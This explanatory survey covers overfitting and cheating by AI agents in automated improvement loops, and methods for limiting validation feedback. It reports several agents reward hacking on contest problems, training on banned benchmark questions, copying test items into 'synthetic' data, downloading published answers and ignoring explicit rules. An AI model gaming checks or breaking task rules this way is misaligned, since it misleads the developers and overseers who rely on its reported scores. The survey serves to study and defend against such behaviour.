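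In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three agents 154 hard contest problems with test files that the agents could read and edit, and kept up to 30% of the tests hidden. In 14 cases, a program passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. They checked these cases by hand and found that seven were reward hacks, three used a shortcut that does not solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Some other shortcuts passed every hidden test. A failed hidden test is good evidence that the visible score is too high, but someone has to read the code to find out why.

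Reward hacking was rare on the 145 problems with clear, correct tests. Codex with GPT-5 did it once, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 three times and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro once. On the nine problems whose tests contained errors or rejected some correct answers, Codex did it four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. A few of those nine problems were almost impossible to pass honestly. In a 2026 update, Gabor and colleagues added newer models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Rates had fallen in successive Anthropic reasoning models, but there was no clear trend across developers. Newer models also solve more of the problems honestly, so they may still cheat on harder ones.

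### Judges that read the code

*EvilGenie* also used language models as judges, which read the problem and the finished program and decide whether the program is a legitimate attempt. On the clear problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. This is limited evidence, because there were only 12 confirmed cases of hacks or shortcuts, and the researchers spot-checked only some of the programs that no method had flagged. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, a post about a benchmark for speeding up code, describes a judge that takes a majority vote of several GPT-5 verdicts. That judge flagged about 30% of the solutions by models that were recent in late 2025.

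*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge on a task much closer to the improvement loop. An agent has ten hours and one GPU to train a small language model to do well on a given benchmark. It may search the internet and run the benchmark any number of times, so the test questions also serve as its validation set. The rules forbid it to train on those questions. A judge based on GPT-5.1 Codex reads the code, and any run it flags gets the score of the untrained model.

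In an extended evaluation, the judge flagged 23 cases of contamination. Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 in 84 runs (14%), and eight of those were on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive case and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. Some agents loaded the benchmark and trained on it directly. Others copied its questions into supposedly synthetic data, or studied the questions their model had failed and wrote similar training examples.

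Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, since Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags, so their results do not establish a general link. The judge can also miss cheating or flag honest runs.

### Leaked answers and faulty scorers

Hiding the validation labels doesn't help if the answers are public. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also tried AIRA2 on 20 research tasks, where it beat the best published result on 11. They then read all the code and found problems in five of those 11. On a set of questions about company finances, one run downloaded the published answers and used them to score a perfect 1.0, against a previous best of 0.78. On another task, the agent trained on the test examples. In the other three, it used existing models that had probably seen the test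 problems or had already learned a very similar task. Four of the six clean results came from models trained from scratch to predict molecular properties.

Indirect leaks are harder to find. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two language models, notes that training data can contain paraphrases and translations of test questions, which a search for matching text misses. Its developers used two similarity measures to find suspicious pairs of training examples and test questions, then had a language model judge each pair. About 3% of these pairs showed severe contamination.

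An unusual jump in a score can reveal a leak. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a model in training at the AI company Poolside. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, rose 20% over a weekend, but it had not improved on other benchmarks. The cause was leftover version history in the task files.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, compared scores on similar benchmarks under standard conditions, where agents could reach known fixes, and under stricter ones. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 scored 91.2% under standard conditions and 82.0% under strict ones. Scores generally fell more for newer models than for older ones, though GPT models did not follow this pattern.

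A faulty scorer can have the same effect as cheating without any attempt to cheat. In the AIRA2 example, a mix-up between text labels and numbers produced a perfect score of zero. The mistake was unintentional, since a comment in the script shows that the agent thought the labels were numbers. The metric was log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Giving each of the three outcomes a probability of one third scores ln 3, or about 1.10, while a score of zero requires giving the actual outcome a probability of 1 every time. Nobody can predict that well which of two answers a person will prefer, so a simple check for implausible scores would have caught the error.

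*RewardHackingAgents* (2026), a benchmark for machine-learning agents, tests separately for changes to the scorer and for the use of test data in training. It records which files the agent opens and changes, and compares the reported score with the true one. The score comparison would catch accidental bugs as well as deliberate changes, and the file records help to tell them apart.

### Literal instructions or a failure to infer intent?

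One view is that these agents do what people ask. In the first recitation study, the agents had instructions to lower the score and no rule against memorisation. Bertran and colleagues went further in their stress test and told agents that only the score mattered. *To Train or To Game*, a commentary on *PostTrainBench*, blames the design of the benchmark, where the easiest way to improve is often illegitimate and the agent sees only which approach scores higher. The results on the faulty problems in *EvilGenie* give this view some support, since agents cheated far more when the tests rejected correct answers.

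But Claude Code refused to write special cases in the recitation study, though it had the same instructions as Codex. The program's purpose, to recognise new recordings, was therefore clear enough for at least one agent to act on. Codex may have understood it too and prioritised the score, but its code doesn't show whether it did.

The literal view does not explain many of the cases in *PostTrainBench*, because training on the test questions broke an explicit rule. Many agents restated the rule in their notes, and one labelled its copied material as exact benchmark samples. Other violations look more like confusion or forgetting. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on a file labelled "train" that contained one benchmark's test questions. In another run, it acknowledged a ban on using a paid service to generate data, then broke it more than four hours later, perhaps because the rule was no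 longer in the text it could read.

If agents cheat only because nobody has told them not to, an instruction should stop them. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of an Anthropic model report, gives cheating rates on tasks that are impossible to complete honestly:

| Model | Task | Without an instruction not to cheat | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
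| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a computer | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Using a computer | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Cheating was less common with the instruction in three of the four comparisons and more common in the fourth, and it never disappeared. These rates are probably higher than in an ordinary improvement loop, where an agent can usually make some honest progress. The gap may narrow late in a run, when the agent has run out of honest improvements but is still told to continue.

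## Do the retained changes hold on new data and larger models?

An edit that still helps on held-out data may fail on data from another source, on a larger model or on a different task. Each test in this table can expose failures that the tests above it would miss.

| Test of the final program | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Held-out data from the same source | Gains that came from luck or from fitting the validation set |
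| Data from another source | Reliance on quirks of one source, such as a hospital's equipment |
| A larger model | Changes that help only at the model size or training time used in the search |
| A different task | Changes that suit one problem and do not improve the method in general |

A program can fail one of the harder tests without having overfitted the validation set. For example, a learning rate can speed up training for every small model and still be wrong for a large one. That learning rate is a real improvement for small models, and whether that is enough depends on how the developer plans to use it.

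### Unseen images from the same source

Zhao and colleagues' agent builds medical image models from a doctor's request. After up to 30 rounds of 40 minutes each, they scored the initial and final models on hidden same-source test images, which they used only once per task.

On six simple tasks, the final model was significantly better on the primary metric in five and only 0.006 better in the sixth. An earlier version of the study gives these test results for three tasks:

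| Task | Metric | Initial model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort skin images into eight diagnoses | AUC | 0.879 | 0.915 |
| Tell melanoma from a harmless mole | AUC | 0.775 | 0.942 |
| Find wrist fractures on X-rays | mAP@50:95 | 0.471 | 0.511 |

AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with a condition than to a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The fracture metric rewards a model for finding fractures and for drawing boxes that fit them closely. All three gains are too large to be due to the choice of test images.

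The agent wrote the initial models itself as minimal working versions, so it had a lot of room to improve them. The test also covers all the retained changes together, so the final model could still have beaten the initial one by this much if three out of ten changes were useless.

### A fracture score with two starting points

In a harder version of the fracture task, 5% of the images had boxes around the fractures, and the rest were labeled only as showing a fracture or not. The agent trained a model on 425 images with boxes, used it to draw boxes on 6,192 others, then trained on both groups. On the test images, the final model found 72% of fractures, up from 51%, with slightly more false alarms among its detections.

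The primary metric here was mAP@50, which accepts looser boxes. It rose by 0.292 on the validation set, from 0.582 to 0.874, but by only 0.057 on the test set, from 0.794 to 0.852. The validation gain appears to overstate the test gain by about 0.23, but nearly all of that difference comes from the initial scores, which were 0.21 lower on the validation set than on the test set. The final scores differed by only 0.02.

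Chance cannot explain that mismatch. According to the study's supplement, 5% of the 16,395 images outside the test set had boxes, or about 820. The agent trained on 425 of these, which leaves at most about 400 for validation. Judging by the confidence intervals on the test set, a score based on 400 images would have a standard error of about 0.02. The initial scores differ by more than ten standard errors, and the final scores differ by between one and two.

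The two initial scores probably come from different versions of the initial model or different ways of scoring it. Another odd result suggests a difference in scoring. On the stricter metric, the initial model in this task scored 0.546 on test data, higher than the 0.511 of the final model in the task where all the images had boxes. The final validation and test scores are the better guide to overfitting, and they suggest there was little.

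### Chest drains as a shortcut

A test set from the same source as the training data can't expose shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that merely tends to accompany the right answer. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show one. In the SIIM-ACR collection of chest X-rays, Zhao and colleagues' drain detector found drains in 59.9% of the training images with a collapsed lung and 10.2% of those without. A model that looked only for drains would reach an AUC of 0.746 on the test images, but it would miss a collapsed lung that nobody has noticed yet, because that patient has no drain.

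The request to the agent warned about this shortcut. The validation objective was still AUC, which does not penalise a model for using drains, so the protection had to come from the edits the agent chose to try. It balanced the training batches so that drains were no longer a good clue. It also added a component that tried to detect drains from the model's internal features, and trained the model to make that harder. The researchers compared the result with a model trained without these measures:

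| Measured on test images | Without the measures | With the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of false alarms that involved a patient with a drain | 60% | 31% |
| Correlation between the prediction and the presence of a drain, after accounting for the true diagnosis | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Median predicted probability of a collapsed lung in patients with a drain but no collapsed lung | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The correlation also fell by nearly half, which suggests that the share of false alarms from patients with a drain didn't fall just because the model raised more false alarms in other patients. The model still used the shortcut to some extent. Patients with a drain made up about 10% of those without a collapsed lung but accounted for 31% of the false alarms.

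In the latest version of the study, the researchers developed the model on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested it on five other collections, ranging from 1,196 images from Nagoya in Japan to 181,739 in Stanford's CheXpert. Hospitals have different machines and patients, so these tests can expose shortcuts that work in only one place. But doctors everywhere insert drains after the diagnosis, so a model that relied on drains could score well at every hospital. Researchers have to measure this reliance separately, as Zhao and colleagues did.

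Their measurements outside the NIH data depend on a drain detector that they trained on NIH images. The detector was 97.1% accurate on held-out NIH images but may make more mistakes on images from other sources. SIIM-ACR, one of the five outside collections, is also less independent than the others because its makers took their images from the NIH collection. Three of six clinicians who tried the system said a model would need extensive external testing before clinical use.

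### From a small language model to a larger one

Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, quotes Karpathy's plan for the leading AI companies to have agents tune small models, then promote the best ideas to larger and larger ones. Karpathy's own two-day run tested this on a small scale. The roughly 20 retained changes were applied to a larger model with a depth of 24, twice that of the model used in the search. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the larger model's "time to GPT-2" fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, about 11%.

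This is the training time a model needs to beat OpenAI's GPT-2 on CORE, a score based on a range of language tasks. The 20 changes therefore had to help on a different measure as well as in a larger model. They would hardly have done so if they had only exploited quirks of the validation text, so at least some of them must have been real improvements.

The comparison used a fixed target score, and nanochat's rules count only the time spent on training steps, not evaluation or logging. It tested all 20 changes together, so it can't establish the blog post's claim that their benefits add up. Some of the changes may do nothing for the larger model, or even slow it down.

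Chance also affects the recorded times. The rules describe CORE as "a little bit noisy", and a run qualifies if it beats GPT-2's 0.2565, so a lucky run can qualify with less training. Three early entries on nanochat's leaderboard scored 0.2585, 0.2578 and 0.2602, so their margins over GPT-2 ranged from 0.0013 to 0.0037. We would need several runs with and without the changes to put an error bar on the 11%.

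On the same leaderboard, the batch size that worked well depended on model size. Half a million tokens had suited a model of depth 12, but doubling the batch to a million helped cut the time from 2.91 to 2.76 hours at depth 26. In the early autoresearch run, with its five-minute limit, the agent had instead halved the batch. Both choices may be right for their own setting, but a developer who used the smaller batch for a large model would probably lose time.

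Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. To find unhelpful components, it removed one at a time from the agents' accumulated changes and reran the training. In the most thorough round, which also retuned some settings, this lowered the record by about 20 steps because some of the retained components were harmful. They could not be detected from the final script's overall score, which was still the best so far.

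### Research agents that improve themselves

An improvement loop can also edit the code of a research agent. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied one to a simplified version of AIDE, the tree-search agent described earlier. The language models stayed the same throughout, and only the code around them changed. The loop worked as follows:

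1. An outer agent rewrites the code of the current best research agent.
2. The new version works on a fixed set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and agent design, with a fixed budget for each task. It sees only public scores.
3. The system scores the solutions on private data and averages the results into a grade.
4. If the grade beats the incumbent's, the new version becomes the incumbent.

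In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop kept seven. The private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by a production agent that people at Weco AI had developed over two years. The grade was useful as a filter, since about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a private grade had beaten the incumbent on the public scores. But because the loop used this grade to choose which rewrites to keep, it was a validation score for the outer loop, and the gain of 0.075 may be partly due to luck.

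The researchers therefore tested the agents on four external benchmarks that had not influenced the search. AIDE₀ is the starting agent, AIDE₄₇ is the incumbent after the rewrite at step 47, and AIDE₈₅ is the final agent. Higher scores are better in every column, and the ranges are one standard error.

| Agent | ALE-Bench (contest score) | MLE-bench (percentile) | FML-bench (improvement, %) | WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) |
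|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1,536 ± 33 | 67.8 ± 0.6 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1,713 ± 26 | 73.0 ± 0.5 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1,790 ± 9 | 72.2 ± 1.1 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-engineered agent | 1,511 ± 35 | 70.8 ± 0.7 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Both improved agents beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks. The weather task is the hardest test of transfer because the agents had to improve a physics-based forecasting model, which was unlike anything in the search, but it is a single task with three runs per agent. AIDE₈₅ clearly beat the human-engineered agent on ALE-Bench and probably beat it on the weather task. Its leads on the other two benchmarks are within about one standard error.

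Most of the transferable progress came early. The two rewrites that the loop kept after step 47 raised the ALE-Bench score by 77 points but made no detectable difference on the other three benchmarks, so they may have helped only with one kind of problem. These results come from the most productive of three complete runs. The other two kept only two and four rewrites.

One component of AIDE₈₅, a penalty on each candidate's distance from the median of the top candidates, has no effect. It was meant to stop the agent from choosing a program with a lucky score, but it never changes the order of the candidates. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the external runs, they found that it had not changed any of the choices. The loop kept the penalty because the version that introduced it had a higher overall grade.

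Other components are more obviously useful in general. AIDE₀ put the full history of its attempts into every prompt, whereas AIDE₈₅ used a short summary, which made its prompts up to 50 times smaller by the end of a run. On benchmarks with a spending limit, this leaves money for more attempts. The gains also carried over to stronger language models, though unevenly. With Claude Fable 5 on MLE-bench, AIDE₈₅ was within one standard error of AIDE₀. The gains were larger on ALE-Bench, but 48 of AIDE₀'s runs ended early because its prompts became too long for the language model.

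The researchers also checked for metric gaming on GPU code, which was not among the search tasks. They counted a case as gaming if code ran faster in isolation but lost more than half of that speedup, or crashed, when they used it to train a model. The rate fell from 55% for AIDE₀ to 39% for AIDE₄₇ and 32% for AIDE₈₅, compared with 39% for the human-engineered agent. With only 38 cases, the difference between 32% and 39% is three cases. The fall from 55% is more convincing, but the experiment does not show which rewrites caused it.

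### Training methods on other tasks and larger models

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a search whose result passed some of the harder tests and failed others. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's answers. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as it would with correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 on the same chat data after five more days.

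| Method | Chat data used in the search | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second best | Slightly lower | 0.75 | Worse than the weak teacher |

The best method transferred almost fully to mathematics and about half as well to coding, where it still doubled the human baseline. The second-best method made coding performance worse, which a developer could not have predicted from the chat scores. Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using its production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. That trial tested only one method and used a simple way of scoring, so the method may still have a small benefit at that scale.

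Anthropic suggested letting agents test their ideas on several datasets during the search. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a later project by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, did this for ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery. Agents wrote training programs, and an evaluator scored the resulting models on three to five benchmarks per behaviour. The score was a geometric mean, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The gains held when the researchers applied a selected method for each behaviour to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

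They then repeated the search with a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page hijack a model. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. Three larger searches on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark, gave similar results. The agents never saw any test questions, so they had not memorised answers. Their training methods suited one style of question, so testing on more questions of that style would probably not have exposed the problem.

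Even with several benchmarks, a higher search score did not always mean a better model. Chen and colleagues took methods from different points in the ranking and had another AI model probe the trained models in open-ended conversations. It rated bad behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is better:

| Position in the search ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
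| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the lower half of the ranking. On deception, the winner was no better than a mid-ranked method. The researchers caution that four methods per behaviour are too few to tell whether progress had stopped or only slowed.

The selected methods also probably made the models worse at following instructions, which the search's main score did not measure. Scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Each drop was small enough to pass the researchers' check for significant harm. But if the methods had no real effect on IFEval and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about one time in a thousand.

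## How should data be split and feedback limited?

The studies that found the least overfitting hid the validation answers from the agent. A developer can build this precaution into a loop by dividing the labelled data into four sets before the agent starts:

| Set | Purpose | What the agent sees | Who holds the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Fit models, find bugs, study mistakes | Everything | The agent |
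| Validation set | Decide which edits to keep | A limited signal, such as "improved" or "not improved" | A separate scoring program |
| Selection set | Choose the final program from a few finalists | Nothing | The scoring program |
| Test set | Measure the chosen program once | Nothing | Someone who takes no part in development |

The search inflates the finalists' validation scores, so the developer compares them again on the selection set. But the winner's selection score is also slightly too high. If five finalists are equally good and their scores have independent standard errors of 0.7 points, the one that scores highest will look about 0.8 points better than it is, on average. Only the test set gives an unbiased score for the chosen program.

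Hidden Consistent Evaluation, the protocol behind AIRA2's steady gains, splits the data the same way. Its selection set made little difference to the results, so a developer who is short of data should merge the validation and selection sets before giving up the test set.

### Keep related records together

A random split is safe only if the records are unrelated. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, illustrate the problem with constructed medical examples:

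| Data | Accuracy with a random split | Accuracy with related records kept together |
|---|---|---|
| 600 brain-wave recordings from 30 people | 97.0% | 71.0% |
| 400 eye scans from 200 patients | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| 600 examinations from three medical centres | 93.0% | 76.7% |

In the first example, a random split puts recordings of the same person in both training and test data, so the model can recognise the person and repeat the diagnosis it learned. In the third example, accuracy ranges from 61% to 89% depending on which centre is left out of training. Baygin and colleagues chose these numbers to explain the mechanism, so they don't measure how large the effect usually is.

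The right split depends on what will be new when people use the model. If an app will serve new users, all the records from one user belong in the same set. If a model will forecast next month's sales, the test data should come from later months than the training data, because a random split would let the model train on sales made after some of those it is tested on.

Related records also reduce the effective amount of data. For a claim about new patients, Baygin and colleagues count 600 recordings from 30 people as 30 independent units. The error margins later in this section assume independent items, so they would be far too narrow if all 600 recordings were counted separately.

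Preparing the data is part of training too. In another constructed example, a script rescales each measurement using the average and spread of the whole dataset, including the test data. Accuracy is 88.3%, compared with 82.5% when the script calculates the average and spread from the training data alone. An agent can easily make this mistake if it has all the measurements and only the test labels are hidden.

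### When a test set becomes a validation set

Looking at a test score is harmless unless the developer changes something because of it. Suppose a developer tests the final program, finds the score disappointing, runs the agent for more rounds and tests again. The test set has then helped decide which program the developer keeps, because a high first score would have ended the project.

Scoring two programs on the test set and reporting the better score introduces only a small bias. If both programs are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the better score on 2,000 test items will be about 0.5 points too high on average. The bias grows as the test set is used more times. Baygin and colleagues consider 50 programs, each with a true accuracy of 86%, and a test set of 200 items. The best of the 50 scores would average 91.2%, even though none of the programs is better than the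 others.

### The Ladder

A loop has to reuse its validation set, but it can give the agent less information about that set. If the agent can receive fewer different replies, it can write fewer different programs in response, so fewer will fit the validation set by chance.

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for contest leaderboards, reports a new score only when it is clearly better than the last one. It works with a loss, such as the share of wrong answers, where lower is better:

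```
Choose a step size η. Set the published best loss to infinity.
For each submission:
1. Calculate its loss on the hidden data.
2. If the loss beats the published best by more than η:
       round it to the nearest multiple of η
       publish the result as the new best
   else:
       publish the old best again.
```

Suppose η is 1 percentage point and the best published error rate is 20%. A program with an error rate of 19.4% gets the reply "20%", and so does one with 35%. A program with an error rate of 18.7% gets the reply "19%".

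The Ladder's published loss can fall only about 1/η times, however many programs the agent submits. Blum and Hardt use this limit to show that the error in the published best loss is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), for k submissions and n items. With full scores, an attacker can produce an error proportional to √(k/n), which grows much faster with k. The guarantee covers only the best loss so far, because the Ladder doesn't report an estimate for every submission.

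The guarantee is also loose. For 5,000 items, 50 submissions and 95% confidence, the best choice of η still gives a margin of about 18.5 points. The Ladder did much better in practice. Blum and Hardt adapted their leaderboard attack to combine only the random lists that had set a new best, then ran it against the Ladder. The resulting error was no larger than one would expect from picking the luckiest single list.

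In these experiments, Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its own step size. It compares each submission item by item with the previous best and requires an improvement of more than one standard error. With 2,000 items, if correctness changes on 10% of them, the required improvement is 0.7 percentage points. When they replayed the submissions from the Kaggle photo contest through this version, only a few neighbouring teams in the top ten changed places.

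The Ladder has a drawback in an improvement loop that it doesn't have in a contest. Suppose the step is 1 point and two edits each produce a real gain of 0.6 points. A human entrant can keep the first edit, add the second, and pass the step with both. A loop that discards every edit without a published improvement would lose both.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) considers an entrant with several accounts, each with its own Ladder, and finds that the data needed for the Ladder's guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Eight parallel agents that exchange results should therefore share one Ladder with one published best score.

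### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues take a different approach in Thresholdout. As long as a model does about equally well on the training data and the hidden data, the agent learns only its training score. The method works as follows:

```
Choose a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B.
Add random noise to T.
For each model the agent asks about:
1. If the budget is used up, stop answering.
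2. Score the model on the training set and on the hidden set.
3. Draw fresh noise and add it to the noisy threshold.
4. If the gap between the two scores is no larger than the result:
       return the training score
   else:
       return the hidden score plus random noise
       subtract 1 from the budget
       draw new noise for T.
```

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. A model that scores 84% on training data and 82% on hidden data gets the reply "84%". A model that scores 90% and 82% gets a reply close to 82%, and the budget falls by one. The noise limits how much any single hidden item can influence the replies.

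The budget limits only the number of times the agent can overfit. In theory, the number of questions it can ask can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set. But the constants in the theorem are so large that 50 questions, with a budget of 7, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, require about 36 million hidden items.

Dwork and colleagues used only 10,000 items in their simulations, and settings that the proof doesn't cover. Thresholdout still prevented the overfitting that had produced an accuracy of 63% on random labels. When they made 20 of the 10,000 variables slightly informative, the simulated analyst still found a good model.

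Thresholdout works poorly for some training code because a large neural network may get nearly all its training examples right, in which case almost every question would use up some of the budget. Dwork and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds even if the first estimate doesn't come from the training set. A developer could therefore get that estimate from an ordinary validation set and use Thresholdout to protect a second one.

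### One-bit feedback

Bertran and colleagues reduce the Ladder's reply to a single bit:

1. Before the run, fix the maximum number of submissions, T, and the maximum number of improvements, K.
2. The agent submits a model, and the scoring program calculates its loss on the hidden validation set.
3. If the loss is lower than the best so far, the program stores the model and replies "improved". Otherwise it replies "not improved".
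4. The run stops after T submissions or K improvements, whichever comes first.

The replies are the agent's only information about the validation set, so we can count everything it could have learned. The first model always counts as an improvement. By the time of the j-th improvement, the other j − 1 must have occurred somewhere among the remaining T − 1 submissions, so the number of possible histories is at most

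Nⱼ = C(T − 1, j − 1).

For a given training set and fixed random choices, each history leads to one model. All these models are therefore fixed before anyone looks at the validation data, and the usual bound for a fixed list applies. If δⱼ is the chance of error allowed at the j-th improvement, the margin is

εⱼ = √( ln(2Nⱼ/δⱼ) / (2n) ).

Bertran and colleagues set T = 50 and K = 7, with an overall error chance of 5% divided equally among the seven improvements. For 5,000 validation items, this gives:

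| Improvement | Possible histories | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

If the agent instead saw every model's exact score, there could be about 5,001⁴⁹ histories before the last submission. The same method would then guarantee a margin of about 20 points, compared with 1.9 points for a single model chosen in advance.

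Longer runs need more data. Karpathy's run had 700 experiments and kept 20 changes. If a run like that had been scored by accuracy on 5,000 items, the margin at the last improvement would be 9.6 points, and bringing it back to 4.7 points would take about 21,000 items.

A more precise calculation for right-or-wrong answers narrows the interval when accuracy is high. On CIFAR-10, where the final model got about 94% of validation images right, the interval shrank from 4.7 points either way to 2.5 below and 2.0 above, which is still too wide to confirm a one-point gain. The bound limits how misleading the best score can be, but it doesn't stop the loop from keeping useless edits, because even the smallest improvement gets the reply "improved".

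On all eight datasets, agents with one-bit feedback performed as well on held-out data as agents with full scores, or slightly better, with three runs for each condition. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between approaches different enough that a yes-or-no reply was sufficient. It may also have helped that the agents started from simple code, with large gains still available, and could have set aside some of their training data to calculate detailed scores of their own. One-bit feedback might do more harm when agents are refining a script that is already strong.

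The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The developer fixes both limits before the run. Choosing them afterwards to get a narrower margin invalidates the bound.
- The validation items are independent and come from the same source as the data the model will meet in use.
- The loss for each item lies between 0 and 1, which excludes bits per byte.
- The agent has no other information about the validation set. A language model that memorised some of the items during its own training would break this assumption, as would a downloaded model that had trained on them.

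Bertran and colleagues banned pretrained models on ImageNet to reduce the last risk. A developer can avoid both problems by collecting validation data after these models have finished training and keeping it private.

### Reusing test data for medical software

Makers of medical software face the same problem over a longer period, because they update their models for years and expert-labelled test data is expensive. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, have studied how to reuse such data. In *Test Data Reuse for the Evaluation of Continuously Evolving Classification Algorithms*, Gossmann, Pezeshk and colleagues (2021) repeatedly retrained several types of model and tested them on the same small dataset. According to the FDA research page *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*,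 the measured AUC rose well above its true value. Thresholdout reduced this bias but made individual measurements less certain.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) presents a method meant to work with smaller datasets. The method also gives the developer one bit per update, approved or not approved. Each test depends on the earlier replies, so ten updates allow 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible tests. Dividing a 5% error allowance equally among them would leave about 0.005% for each, so few good updates would pass.

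This is stricter than necessary, because most of those tests never happen and successive versions of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Feng and colleagues' methods let the developer reserve more of the allowance for likely histories and reuse the share of each approved update. They also account for the similarity between versions. In their experiments, these methods approved substantially more of the beneficial updates than earlier methods did, while still controlling the error rate.

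FDA guidance supports keeping test data strictly separate from development. The forum post *references for independence of training and testing data sets for device validation* quotes an FDA principle that training and test data should be independent, with attention to patients, data acquisition and sites. Innolitics, a consultancy, quotes FDA guidance on radiology software that recommends a "firewall" between the algorithm's developers and any knowledge of the test data. The guidance compares this to clinical trials, where people who propose changes to a trial must not know its interim results.

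International rules are still developing. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a non-binding draft from a forum of medical device regulators, lists data separation, access control, logging and auditing as ways to protect development and validation data from theft and tampering. It does not present them as defences against overfitting. In the United States, an FDA agenda lists the final guidance on managing AI-enabled device software as still to come. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

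### What the restrictions cost

The model can't learn from the data in the other three sets. After the final choice, the developer can recover some of that data by rerunning the winning script on the training, validation and selection sets together. This should happen before the last test, so that the test measures the model people will actually use.

Limited feedback also makes debugging harder, as Xu and colleagues found in their programming contests. A developer can avoid most of this difficulty by setting aside part of the training data as a practice set and showing the agent every score and wrong answer on it. Overfitting the practice set wastes time but gives the agent no information about the validation set.

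When a candidate crashes on hidden data, the agent needs to know why, but a free-text error message can contain some of that data. The scoring program can instead return one of a fixed set of codes, such as "out of memory" or "wrong number of predictions". These codes also reveal some information, so a strict calculation of the margin would have to count them as additional replies.

### How large should the test set be?

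Suppose a developer wants to confirm that the final program is one percentage point more accurate than the original, and scores both on the same test items. If d is the share of items on which one program is right and the other wrong, and g is the true gain, the number of test items needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g².

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. With d = 0.10 and g = 0.01, the answer is about 7,800 items. Other cases give:

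| True gain | Programs differ on 5% of items | On 10% | On 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 15,700 | 31,400 | 62,800 |
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,900 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many items. With 100 test items, and results that differ between the two programs on 10% of them, the gain would have to be about 8.5 points for the same chance of detecting it. If the developer scored the two programs on separate test sets, and both programs were about 80% accurate, each set would need about 25,000 items to detect a one-point gain.

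These figures are for comparing two trained models. To find out whether one training script is better than another, the developer also has to run each script several times with different random seeds, because a larger test set doesn't reduce the random variation between training runs.

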